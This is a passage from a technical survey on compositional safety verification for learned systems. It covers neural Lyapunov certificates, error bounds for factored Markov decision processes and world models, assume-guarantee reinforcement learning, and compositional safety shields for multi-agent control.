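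The team learned these functions from samples and did not verify them, so it calls them only "candidate" Lyapunov functions, and the results are not proofs. A low training loss would not prove the functions correct either. The loss penalises both the "if" part of the contract being true and the "then" part being false. The component with the largest V always makes the "if" part true, so the loss can't reach 0 even for a perfect certificate.

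In *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis of Interconnected Nonlinear Systems*, Liu and colleagues obtained formal proofs for ten coupled oscillators with two variables each. The solver dReal could not have handled all 20 variables at once, so they proved that if every other oscillator stays below a certain level of its Lyapunov function, each oscillator falls to a lower level and stays there. The solver could check each neighbour's effect separately, so it never had to handle more than four variables at a time.

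Coupling greatly reduced the region that could be verified, even though each coupling coefficient was below 0.1 in magnitude. In the sparser of two networks, the best neural certificates covered levels up to 0.33 times a reference value, apparently the level certified for uncoupled oscillators. In the denser network, they reached at most 0.23, and one of the three neural architectures certified nothing. Conventional polynomial functions reached only 0.15 in the sparser network and 0.09 in the denser one. Verifying the best neural certificates took about ten hours for each network.

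In a 2025 study, Zhou and colleagues extended verification to learned dynamics, covering microgrids, drone formations, and platoons that mix automated and human-driven vehicles. Training and verification from scratch took about 30 minutes for a platoon of ten vehicles but exceeded the four-hour limit for a platoon of 50. Reusing certificates for vehicles in equivalent positions cut the time for the larger platoon to about 18 minutes.

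The team also compared its controller with one trained by Zhang and colleagues' method. Under a strong, slow disturbance, Zhang's controller multiplied speed fluctuations by up to 1.12 from one vehicle to the next, and the team's by up to 0.99. At 1.12 per vehicle, a fluctuation would triple over ten vehicles. This is consistent with the theory behind Zhang's method, which concerns eventual return to the target rather than string stability.

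### Reusing certificates in larger systems

Reuse is attractive because each local condition involves only a component and its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues match every neighbourhood in the large system to one in the small system. Both papers by Zhou and colleagues instead map all the components of the new system one-to-one to those of the old system, which is impossible if the new system is larger. Matching each neighbourhood separately fixes the argument in the 2025 paper, because a row-sum condition holds for the large system if it holds in every neighbourhood.

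The 2026 paper reports training certificates for three vehicles in about 37 minutes and reusing them for 300, whereas training from scratch took two hours for six vehicles and timed out for 30. Its barrier conditions transfer between matching neighbourhoods, but its convergence proof uses the eigenvalues of the whole matrix, which can become too large as a system grows, as the chain of five components shows. If each vehicle reacts only to those ahead, the length of the line doesn't affect the eigenvalues. The vehicles in the study share their states with one another, so the convergence result for 300 seems to need a separate check.

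One-way influence also helps when engineers extend a system. If a verified group does not react to new members, only the new members need certificates. In the 2025 study, adding five vehicles to a verified group of five this way cut verification time from 236 to 61 seconds. Total time fell by only 12% because most of it was spent on training.

### Allowing for model error

A proof about a learned model applies to the real system only if it leaves room for the model's error. In the 2025 paper, the Lyapunov inequality must hold for the learned model with an extra margin of at least

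L_V × [ê + ½(L_f + L_m)|Δ|].

Here ê is the largest model error measured on a grid of states and inputs, and |Δ| is the diagonal of one grid cell. The constants L_V, L_f and L_m limit how quickly the Lyapunov function, the real dynamics and the learned model can change. The second term in the brackets accounts for modelling errors between grid points. The 2026 formula omits this term, so as printed it accounts only for errors at the grid points.

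The bound requires a limit on how quickly the real dynamics can change, which the 2025 paper assumes is known from physics. It also requires a measurement of the real system at every grid point. A component with two variables of its own, two from a neighbour and one disturbance has five inputs, so a grid with 100 values per input has ten billion points. Both studies used simulated systems, where such measurements are possible in principle.

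The margin also rules out a proof of exact convergence. At the target, with no disturbance, every Lyapunov function is 0, so the inequality would require the next value to be negative. Lyapunov functions are never negative, so the condition in both papers fails at the target. Engineers can apply it outside a small region around the target and prove that the system reaches that region. The coupled pair has the same limitation, since with a model error of w, one can prove only that the deviations approach 5w.

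### What the conditions exclude

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the chosen certificates. The pair with opposite coupling signs fails the small-gain test but is stable. Liu and colleagues' method also adds up the worst-case effects of all neighbours, even if those effects could never occur together. A failed check may therefore mean that the system is unsafe, that the Lyapunov functions are poorly chosen, or that the bounds are too loose.

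Other recent work aims to reduce the need for an explicit model. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) constructs a partial barrier for each subsystem from data and combines them using small-gain reasoning. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) derives a barrier for an infinite network from certificates of its subsystems. Both methods still need conditions under which the local certificates can be combined.

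If two components are too strongly coupled to verify separately, engineers can redesign their controllers to react less to each other, or verify the pair as one component. Merging them lets the proof use cancellations that separate bounds leave out, but the verifier must handle the variables of both components at once.

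## Factored Markov decision processes and how local model errors add up

The dynamics models in the previous section predict a single next state, with a limit on how far the real one can differ. Engineers usually model systems affected by chance, such as machine failures or other drivers' choices, as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each state and action, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A policy specifies the action to take in each state.

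In a factored Markov decision process, the state is a list of m variables, and the next value of each variable depends on the action and on only a few current variables, called its parents. The transition function is then a product of small factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = P₁(s₁′ | parents₁, a) × P₂(s₂′ | parents₂, a) × … × Pₘ(sₘ′ | parentsₘ, a).

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) uses the example of an administrator managing a ring of computers who can reboot one per time step. Each computer is either working or failed, and the parents of its state are its own previous state and that of the computer before it in the ring. A working computer is still working one step later with probability 0.95 if the one before it works, but only 0.475 if the one before it has failed.

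A factored model needs far fewer numbers than a full transition table. Suppose there are 20 binary variables, each with three parents. Each factor has 2³ = 8 parent settings and needs one probability for each, so 160 numbers describe the effect of an action. A full table for the same action would have a row for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) states and a column for each possible next state, or about 1.1 trillion entries.

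Each factor is a component whose inputs are its parents. The contract for a factor learned from data guarantees that, for every setting of the parents, the learned probabilities are within ε of the true ones.

### From factor errors to a whole run

The usual measure of error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Any two distributions at total variation ε can be sampled together so that their draws differ with probability ε. For example, if one coin lands heads with probability 0.500 and another with probability 0.501, a simulation can use the same random number to decide both tosses, and the coins will land differently only 0.1% of the time.

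Now imagine running the true process and the learned model side by side from the same state, with the same action, and drawing each variable's next value in this way. Variable i disagrees with probability at most εᵢ, so the probability that any variable disagrees is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ.

This sum therefore bounds the total variation between the true and learned transition functions. *Optimistic Initialization and Greediness Lead to Polynomial Time Learning in Factored MDPs* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2009) uses the same bound but states it for the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation.

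If 20 factors are each off by at most 0.001, the whole transition is off by at most 0.02 per step. A run of 50 steps involves 1,000 draws, and the true and predicted draws can be coupled so that they all agree with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The true and predicted probabilities of any event during the run, such as a collision, can therefore differ by at most about 63 percentage points. Adding the errors would give a bound of 1,000 × 0.001 = 100%, which holds for any two probabilities.

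The 63% is discouraging, but it can't be improved without further information. Suppose a machine has 20 parts, each of which fails with probability 0.001 per step, and the learned model rounds this probability to 0. Every factor meets its contract, and the model predicts that the machine never fails, but the probability that at least one part fails within 50 steps is 63%.

To bring the bound down to 1%, each factor's error would have to be at most about 0.00001. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all 160 probabilities to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes about 4.4 million observations of each parent setting, or at least 35 million transitions per action. Estimating them to within 0.00001 takes 10,000 times as many. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 need fewer observations, but errors too small to notice in one factor still matter over a long run.

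### What the sum assumes

The calculation fails if the model leaves out a parent. In the ring of computers, suppose the model predicts each computer's state only from its own past. The true probability that a working computer keeps working is 0.95 if its neighbour works and 0.475 if its neighbour has failed, so any single prediction is wrong by more than 0.23 in at least one case. If neighbours worked 99% of the time in the training data, the learned probability would be about 0.945, which is nearly correct when the neighbour works but about 0.47 too high when it has failed.

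The random influences on different variables must also be independent within a time step. A shared cause can make the product wrong even if every factor is exactly right, as with the two detectors that miss the same frames because of glare. Suppose two computers share a power supply that fails 1% of the time, and nothing else goes wrong. The total variation between the product and the truth is then about 0.02, as much as the 20 small errors above contributed together. Engineers can repair the model by adding the power supply as a variable, or by making one computer's new state a parent of the other's. The sum of errors is still a valid bound after either repair.

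Finally, the error bound has to hold for every parent setting and every action, not just on average over the data. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider this impractical for most learned models, because it requires data from all parts of the state space. A car's world model would need to be accurate even about how the car might tumble in a crash. They instead measure the average error on states that the current policy visits. A small average error is easier to achieve, but their guarantee has an extra term for the difference between those states and the ones an optimal policy would visit.

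Factoring makes it easier for the training data to cover every case, since eight parent settings are far fewer than a million states. But a policy can still lead to settings that were rare in the data. For example, data from a well-maintained network contains few examples of what happens when a computer and its neighbours are all down.

### The simulation lemma

Much of the theory of learned models concerns rewards instead of safety. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount γ below 1. The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's true value V and its value V̂ in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and its transitions are off by at most ε in total variation, then

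|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

The lemma dates from work on exploration by Kearns and Singh. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that its proof lets the model misplace a further share ε of the probability at every step, which eventually amounts to more than all of it. They instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. At least a share 1 − ε of the overlap survives each step, as in the side-by-side simulation above, which gives

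|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

The table applies both bounds to the model with 20 factors, where ε is 0.02, assuming that the rewards are exact.

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Original bound | Bound from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 66 |

With a discount of 0.99, the original bound is almost twice the largest possible value, so it is uninformative. The newer bound is informative but still large. Lobel and Parr show that it is exact for a process with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and one that gives nothing. If the model wrongly includes a probability ε of moving from the first state to the second, the error in value equals the bound.

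These bounds limit how much a single policy's value can differ between the model and the real system. If engineers choose the policy that does best in the model, its true value can fall short of the best achievable value by up to twice the bound.

### Models that predict a single next state

Total variation is not useful for a deterministic model, because it counts a predicted position that is wrong by a millimetre as complete disagreement. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, therefore measure errors as distances. ε_dyn is the largest distance between the predicted and true next states, and ε_rew is the largest error in the learned reward. If 20 variables are each off by at most 0.001, ε_dyn is at most √20 × 0.001, or about 0.0045.

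The bound also needs three Lipschitz constants, which limit how quickly a function's output can change with its input. L_f applies to the dynamics, L_r to the reward and L_π to the policy. The difference between the true and predicted returns is then at most

ε_rew/(1 − γ) + γL_r(1 + L_π)ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))],

provided that γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1.

If the predicted state is a distance d from the true one, the policy's actions differ by up to L_π·d, so the next states differ by up to L_f(1 + L_π)d, plus any new error. The condition requires the discount to shrink future rewards faster than the factor L_f(1 + L_π) can enlarge the error.

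This condition is too strict for many ordinary systems. The car in the section on perception contracts steers back by half its distance from the lane centre at each step. Without wind or perception errors, its dynamics are p′ = p + a and its policy is a = −0.5p, so L_f is 1 and L_π is 0.5. The condition then holds only if γ is below 2/3, which gives little weight to anything more than a few steps ahead. Yet the car is stable, and an error in its position halves at every step. Lipschitz constants measure only the size of an effect, so the condition doesn't account for the steering opposing the deviation. Small-gain conditions likewise leave out the sign of a coupling.

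Timor and colleagues leave open what happens when the condition fails. Over a fixed number of steps, the accumulated error stays finite, but with a growth factor of 1.5 it could exceed a billion times the one-step error after 50 steps.

Where the condition did hold, the team tested the bound on 525 simulated configurations and found no violations. The bound was almost exact in the extreme cases, but at the median it was about 65 times too large. The team recommends learning representations in which the three constants are small, but warns that this may make the predictions less accurate.

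### Why a factored model has no factored answer

The results so far limit how wrong a model can be. Engineers also have to compute its predictions, where state explosion is again a problem. A factored model with 160 numbers per action can still have a million states, and the answer to a question about the model may depend on all of them.

Variables that start out independent quickly become correlated. In a ring of 20 computers where each computer's state influences the next, influence travels one computer per step, so within ten steps every pair of computers has some common influence. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) shows a small network in which all variables are fully correlated by the third time slice, although each has only a few parents. Unless the process splits into parts that never interact, an exact description of the probabilities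 eventually needs an entry for every joint state.

The value function has the same problem. Guestrin and colleagues note that even trivial factored models can have value functions without factored structure. In the ring, the best computer to reboot may depend on the status of every other computer, because repairing one delays repairing the rest, which lets failures spread.

### Keeping the variables apart by force

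Boyen and Koller studied monitoring, the task of maintaining a probability distribution over a hidden state and updating it after each observation. Their method divides the state variables into groups. After each update, it keeps the distribution within each group and discards the correlations between groups, which introduces a new error at every step.

These errors stay bounded if the process is random enough to forget its past. The mixing rate μ measures this. For two possible current states, compare the distributions over the next state and add up the probability they have in common; μ is the smallest such overlap for any pair. One step of the process reduces the relative entropy between the true and approximate distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, by at least a factor of 1 − μ. If each approximation adds at most ε, the expected error never exceeds

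ε + (1 − μ)ε + (1 − μ)²ε + … = ε/μ.

The mixing rate of a large system can be very small. If 20 independent switches each flip with probability 0.1, a single switch has a mixing rate of 0.2, but all 20 together have a rate of at most about 0.0001, because two opposite joint states are unlikely to lead to the same next state. Boyen and Koller prove that the rate of 0.2 still applies if the approximate distribution treats the switches as independent, whatever the true distribution is.

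When the groups interact, the guaranteed rate falls to (μ/r)^q, where each group depends on at most r groups and influences at most q. Influencing many groups therefore lowers the guaranteed rate much more than depending on many, because a value that has spread widely is hard to erase.

The team tested three groupings of the ten variables in a model of freeway traffic:

| Grouping | Guaranteed mixing rate | Average error | Speed-up over exact tracking |
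|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5, two weakly linked groups | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 | 15 times |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1, a finer split of those groups | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.015 | 20 times |
| 3 + 3 + 4, chosen without regard to the links | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.13 | 20 times |

The choice of grouping changed the error by a factor of about 200. The theory correctly predicted that the third grouping would be the worst, but its bounds are far too loose to estimate the actual error. For the first grouping, the bound ε/μ is 25 million times the error of a single approximation, but the measured error stayed small throughout runs of 1,000 steps.

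This kind of forgetting helps little with safety. A car that has crashed stays crashed, so the overlap between the futures of a crashed car and a safe one can't exceed the safe car's chance of crashing in the next step. If that chance is one in a million, the mixing rate is at most one in a million. The bound is also an average over possible observations. The sequences of observations that matter most for safety are often unlikely ones, and Boyen and Koller warn that the error may be large after an unlikely sequence.

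### Approximating the value function

Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value function by a weighted sum of small functions, V(s) = w₁h₁(s) + … + wₖhₖ(s), each of which involves only a few variables. For the computer network, one function per machine indicates whether that machine works. The expected next value of such a function depends only on the parents of its variables, so a program can compute it without enumerating all the states.

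One of their two algorithms chooses the weights by linear programming, under the constraint that for every state and action

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of V at the next state).

With 20 computers, this amounts to about 22 million constraints. They all hold if the largest violation over all states is at most 0. The violation is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few variables, so a program can find its maximum by removing one variable at a time. To maximise f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃), for example, it first finds the largest value of g for each x₂ and stores these values in a small table. It then maximises the sum of f and the table entry over x₁ and x₂, without listing all combinations of the three variables. Guestrin and colleagues turn these steps into a short list of constraints that is equivalent to the long one.

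The method works well on sparse networks but loses its advantage on dense ones, where the intermediate tables grow to include most of the variables. In the experiments, it handled networks of over 130 computers, with more than 10⁴⁰ states, and its running time grew only polynomially with the number of computers. The true optimum was available for comparison only for networks of up to ten computers.

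For larger networks, the other algorithm, approximate policy iteration, comes with an error bound. If it converges, the resulting policy's value falls short of the optimum by at most 2γφ/(1 − γ), where φ is the largest one-step inconsistency in V. With the team's discount factor of 0.95, this bound is 38φ. The quality of the policy still depends on the functions hⱼ, which a person has to choose.

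The linear program could also help prove safety, although Guestrin and colleagues used it only for planning. Any V that satisfies the constraints is at least as large as the true optimal value. If the only reward is 1 for entering an unsafe state, after which the process ends, V is an upper bound on the model's discounted probability of failure under every policy. V then acts as a probabilistic barrier certificate that is built from local functions and can be checked without listing every state. The bound may be too high to be useful if the chosen functions fit badly.

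### Replacing the rest of the system with a predictor

An agent may need only a small part of a large model. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives the example of a waiter who needs to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook prepares it. The paper's method, influence-based abstraction, keeps the variables that directly affect one agent's observations and rewards, and replaces everything else with a prediction of its influence on them.

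For example, a planetary rover moving towards a target is more likely to succeed if a satellite has sent it a route plan. The satellite's decision depends on its battery and perhaps on requests from other rovers. The local model contains only the rover's position and whether a plan is available. At each step, the model needs the probability that the satellite sends a plan, given what the rover has seen so far.

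The prediction has to use the history because the hidden variables depend on what happened earlier. If the satellite has just sent several plans, its battery may be low, so it is less likely to send one next time. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that if the small model includes the right parts of the local history, its best policy is also the best policy in the full system.

The cost is in the histories. A record of whether a plan was available at each of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible values, each with its own probability to compute. Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, therefore train a neural network to predict the influence from samples of the full model. For a run of h steps with rewards of at most |R| in size, they show that the resulting policy loses at most

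2h²|R| × (largest error of the predictor over all histories),

where the error is the sum of absolute differences in probability. For 50 steps and rewards of at most 1, the multiplier is 5,000. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, out of a total reward of up to 50, the predictor's error must be at most 0.0002 for every history, including those that never appear in the training data. Congeduti and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute this largest error for big problems. They found that error estimates from test data correlated well with the actual loss, which helps in choosing between predictors but isn't a guarantee. Since the factor h² comes from the same kind of reasoning as the original simulation lemma, the overlap argument would probably reduce it.

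In assume-guarantee terms, the predictor is the rover's assumption about its surroundings, and it holds only while the other agents keep their policies. If engineers retrain the satellite, the rover's predictor may be wrong even though the rover has not changed. If both learn at once, each one's predictor is based on a policy the other no longer follows.

### Learning with and without a known structure

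Known parents reduce the amount of experience needed to learn a good policy. Szita and Lőrincz prove this for an algorithm that starts with an absurdly optimistic model, in which every untried action leads to a "garden of Eden" with huge rewards. The agent always takes the action that looks best, so it explores until experience has corrected the model. With high probability, the number of steps on which it chooses a clearly inferior action is at most proportional to

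m⁴ × N × |A| / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁴),

apart from the scale of the rewards and logarithmic terms. Here m is the number of variables, N the number of parent settings per factor, |A| the number of actions and ε the tolerated loss.

The number of joint states doesn't appear in the formula. For 20 two-valued variables with three parents each, m⁴N is about 1.3 million, roughly the same as the number of states, so the formula offers little advantage. For 40 such variables, m⁴N is about 20 million, while there are about a trillion states. "Inferior" here means worse than an approximate planner's solution, not worse than the true optimum, because no known planner finds near-optimal policies for all factored models in polynomial time.

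The theorem assumes that the agent knows the parents and the reward function. Szita and Lőrincz found few attempts to learn the parents from data, though one of these methods runs in polynomial time. If there are 20 variables, each has only 1,140 possible sets of three parents, so the candidates are easy to list. It is hard to rule out any effect from the other 17 variables, because finite data can show only that an effect is small.

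The guarantee can still hold if a factor omits variables that have a small effect on it. If changing the omitted variables shifts the factor by at most τ in total variation, omitting them adds at most τ to its error. Adding τ = 0.001 to the earlier 0.001 raises the bound for 20 factors over 50 steps from 63% to 86%. But confirming τ directly would mean testing 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, settings of the omitted variables for each setting of the known parents. Changing one variable at a time isn't enough, because two variables may have no effect separately and a large one together, such as two backup pumps that matter only when both have failed.

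All of this also assumes a list of variables, each with few parents. The next two sections discuss neural models that learn such variables from images and the problems caused by choosing the wrong coordinates.

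## Training and splitting world models into verifiable parts

The factored models of the previous section come with a list of variables, but a network trained on images does not. Engineers can build the parts of a learned model separately and train each towards its contract, or they can train one large model and look for ways to split it. Either way, three claims need separate evidence. A designer can ensure that the model has modules by choosing a modular architecture, but needs empirical evidence that the modules match separate mechanisms in the world and a proof that each module meets its contract.

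### Turning a contract into a training signal

A network learns by small adjustments that reduce a numerical loss, so a contract that is simply true or false gives it no direction in which to improve. The contract for the crosswind car required |c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| to be less than 1.25. A suitable loss for one pair of readings is

max(0, |c(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| − 1.25),

which is 0 when the network is within the limit and grows with the size of the violation. Vehicle, the language in which Daggitt and colleagues wrote that contract, can generate a loss from the same text that goes to the verifier.

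Requirements that extend over time need a score for a whole trajectory. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes Signal Temporal Logic, in which each basic statement compares a measured quantity with a threshold. The logic's robustness function scores how far a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. For "always within 1 metre of the lane centre", the score is the smallest value of 1 − |p| along the trajectory, where p is the car's position relative to the centre in metres. A car whose greatest distance from the centre is 0.9 metres scores 0.1, and one that reaches 1.3 metres scores −0.3. For "eventually", the score is the largest value instead of the smallest.

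A loss of 0 on the training samples doesn't prove the contract, but it makes it more likely that a verifier will succeed afterwards.

### Learning against the worst permitted neighbour

A component that shares its surroundings with other learning components also needs an assumption about what they will do. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023) train each component in a game against an opponent that takes the place of its neighbours and may do anything the assumption allows. The component chooses actions to maximise the probability of meeting its guarantee, and an automaton tracks its progress and supplies the reward. The component receives only coarse information about its neighbours, such as the states of their automata.

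Let v₁ and v₂ be the success probabilities that two components can secure against their worst opponents. Kazemi and colleagues prove that

P(both guarantees hold) ≥ v₁ × v₂.

The proof is by induction on the number of remaining steps. Given the current states, the components' random moves are independent, so the expected product of their remaining values equals the product of the expectations. A component's real neighbour can't be worse for it than the opponent. For nine components at 0.99 each, the bound is about 0.91. As in a factored Markov decision process, the product is invalid if components share a random cause within a time step.

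A corollary restates the bound for unlimited time, assuming that the neighbours eventually meet their own guarantees. As printed, it seems to fail for components that wait for each other, like Rushby's pair in the section on the assume-guarantee rule. Suppose the first component also has a 1% chance of setting its variable to 1 unprompted at the first step. Each component is certain to succeed if the other does, so the corollary gives a bound of 100%. The true probability that both succeed is 1%.

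The team trained controllers for two agents swapping places on a small grid, for sixteen heated rooms in a ring and for nine road intersections. Because the components in each system were alike, it could train one controller and copy it. Training on a laptop took 10 minutes for the grid, 10 minutes for the rooms and 100 minutes for the intersections. Each intersection's controller had to keep its queue to at most 20 cars for 100 steps, and could observe only whether neighbouring queues were below 10, between 10 and 20, or above 20.

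For the rooms and intersections, the team estimated success from 1,000 simulated runs per policy, so the product rule is proved but the learned controllers' contracts are not. The grid is deterministic, so one successful run there is enough to prove that a controller meets its contract.

Half of the rooms' contract is easy to prove by hand. Each room must stay between 17 and 23 degrees, and must at some point be between 21 and 22. With the heater fixed at 30%, the published equations simplify to

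T′ = 0.45(Tₗ + Tᵣ) + 0.028T + 1.305,

where Tₗ and Tᵣ are the temperatures of the neighbouring rooms. If all three temperatures are between 17 and 23, T′ is between 17.08 and 22.65. By the usual induction over time, a ring of any size therefore stays in range forever. Getting a room to 21 degrees requires more heat at the right moments, and this is what the controller has to learn.

### Safety filters that rely on one another

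A shield, the filter introduced earlier for the taxiing robot, blocks unsafe actions and lets the policy choose among the rest. The policy can be any neural network, because the proof concerns only the shield. But the computation needed to construct a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) therefore computes a separate shield for each agent.

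Their main example is a line of ten cars, in which each car must keep a distance between 0 and 200 metres from the one ahead. A car in the middle can't guarantee this alone, because if the car behind hits it, both cars stop and it can no longer control its distance to the car ahead. A shield for it exists only on the assumption that the car behind never hits it, which that car's own shield guarantees.

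The general rule orders the agents. To build the shield for agent i, the method removes from the model every action that would break the guarantees of agents 1 to i − 1. It then keeps only the variables that agent i can observe and computes a shield that enforces agent i's guarantee. If the shields always leave at least one joint action available, together they keep the whole system safe. The reasoning is not circular because each agent relies only on the guarantees of earlier agents.

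With three cars and the full range of distances, a single shield for the whole system was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. When the team reduced the maximum distance to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and each of the nine controlled cars could use a copy of it.

The guarantees also make learning easier. Since no car is hit from behind, each car's driving doesn't depend on the cars behind it. The team could therefore train the policies one at a time, starting with the front car. The table gives the lowest cost reached by this method and by two alternatives, including MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together. The second task is a chemical plant with ten connected storage tanks.

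| Training method | Ten cars | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| With shields, one agent at a time | 26,435 | 172 |
| With shields, all agents as one | only slightly below 71,871, the cost of random actions | 292 |
| MAPPO without shields | 16,854 | 291 |

The best MAPPO policy for the cars had a lower cost because it drove very close to the car ahead and risked a crash. The shielded cars had no safety violations in the tests, as the theorem predicts. The theorem applies to a discretised model that people wrote. People also chose the guarantees, a task Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

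Some tasks have no suitable order, because each agent needs a guarantee from the other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the choice (1, 1) is unsafe. If each agent's shield has to ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both shields must forbid 1. If agent 2 guarantees that it will always choose 0, agent 1 may choose 1, and the team can reach the rewarding combination (1, 0).

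To certify a set of such promises, a program first checks that together they imply the safety requirement. It then starts with the set of all joint states and repeatedly deletes states in which an agent has broken a promise. It also deletes a state if there is no way to give each agent its own list of permitted actions so that every combination of listed actions leads to a state still in the set. The promises are certified if the starting state remains when no more states can be deleted. The remaining set is an invariant, so the agents may rely on one another's promises, even circularly.

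Although the agents act separately, this calculation covers the joint states of the environment and an automaton for each promise, so it doesn't avoid state explosion. Brorholt and colleagues' rule avoids the joint calculation by requiring an order.

Adalat and colleagues tested six environments. In one, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back. If the runner can't rely on the others to stay on their plates, its shield must keep it out of the doorways. In this environment and two others, no independent shields can meet the chosen safety requirement. In the largest cases, the program examined up to 12,001 combinations of promises and certified up to 390. During training, a selection algorithm tries the certified combinations and favours those that earn more reward. It switches combinations only between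 episodes, so a poor choice lowers the reward without affecting safety.

### Contracts with a required success rate

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) use contracts that any capable agent can fulfil. They describe a team's task as an automaton whose steps are events, such as pressing a particular plate. Their program splits this automaton into one small automaton per event, which records whether the event may be needed later, is available now or can no longer be required. They prove that the small automata together reproduce the original task. Each event's contract has a time limit and a required probability of success.

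Training alternates with planning. An optimiser assigns events to agents and sets the required probabilities so that the team reaches its overall target with as little further improvement from the agents as possible. The agents then train on the events where they fall furthest short of those probabilities, and the optimiser plans again with the new success rates.

In one maze, a king, a knight and a rook open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The king completed its first event in 1% of attempts, so the optimiser switched to another route that used the knight for some of the work. By the end of training, the six events on that route had estimated success rates of 98% to 100%, which multiply to about 96%. In three other tasks, the method succeeded in all final evaluations across five training runs, and the comparison methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train.

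The contracts require success from every state in which an event might begin, but Klukas and Neary estimate success from sampled runs and say these estimates are "not certified lower bounds". They also assume that only one event is in progress at a time and that waiting agents do not interfere. These assumptions remove the mutual dependence that makes convoys and traffic difficult.

### World models with modules built in

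All the methods so far train or restrict agents in an environment that someone else has modelled or simulated. When the environment model is learned, its parts may not match the parts of the world.

*Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019) presented an early design for modular prediction, a network made of several small recurrent networks, each with its own memory and update rule. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) explains that at each moment the k modules most relevant to the input become active, and modules exchange information through attention, a learned weighting of messages. The motivating example is two balls, which a model can treat as separate mechanisms even though gravity couples them weakly.

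Sparse communication makes such a network modular, but it doesn't provide an interface for a contract. The input determines which modules are active, so a verifier has to allow for every possible combination. If four of ten modules are active at each step, there are 210 possible combinations per step. Even a weak influence between modules needs a numerical bound, as in the small-gain conditions for coupled dynamics.

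Later designs divide the world into objects or factors, and BRICKS-WM separates the agent from its background. Boyd and colleagues list the reported benefits of object-based and factored models as better generalisation, learning from less data, interpretability, the ability to generate new combinations, and robustness to noise. These benefits improve the models' prediction and use, but none of them guarantees safety.

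Accurate prediction doesn't show that the modules match the world either. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that representations trained only to predict often lose the modular structure needed to work out the effect of an intervention. One cause, explained in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), is that a hidden factor can influence both the action taken in the training data and its result.

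Suppose that roads are wet half the time, and that drivers brake early on 90% of wet roads but only 10% of dry ones. On wet roads, cars skid 20% of the time after early braking and 40% after late braking. On dry roads, the figures are 1% and 2%. Early braking halves the risk on either surface. But across both surfaces combined, cars skid 18.1% of the time after early braking and 5.8% after late braking, because most early braking happens on wet roads. A model with no variable for the road surface can reproduce these combined figures exactly. If a planner uses the model and always brakes late, cars will skid 21% of the time.

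A contract guaranteeing a skid rate of at most 6% after late braking would pass every test on the original data but fail once the planner was in control. In a modular model, the error can also spread to other modules that use the wrong prediction as input.

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) gives a model's internal variables an explicit causal structure to make predictions about interventions more reliable. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), sparse causal links can improve generalisation once the state variables are given. Finding those variables is a separate problem, and the next section describes how attempts to find them fail.

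### Where a trained model can be cut

Boyd and colleagues instead start with a finished model and ask when it is equivalent to several smaller ones. They represent a model as a transducer, a machine with a hidden memory that turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs. A transducer is defined by the probability of producing output y and moving to memory state r′, given input x and current memory state r.

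Suppose transducer T has memory r and output y, and transducer U receives both x and y, has memory s and produces output z. The combined machine follows the rule

V(rs → r′s′; y, z | x) = T(r → r′; y | x) × U(s → s′; z | x, y).

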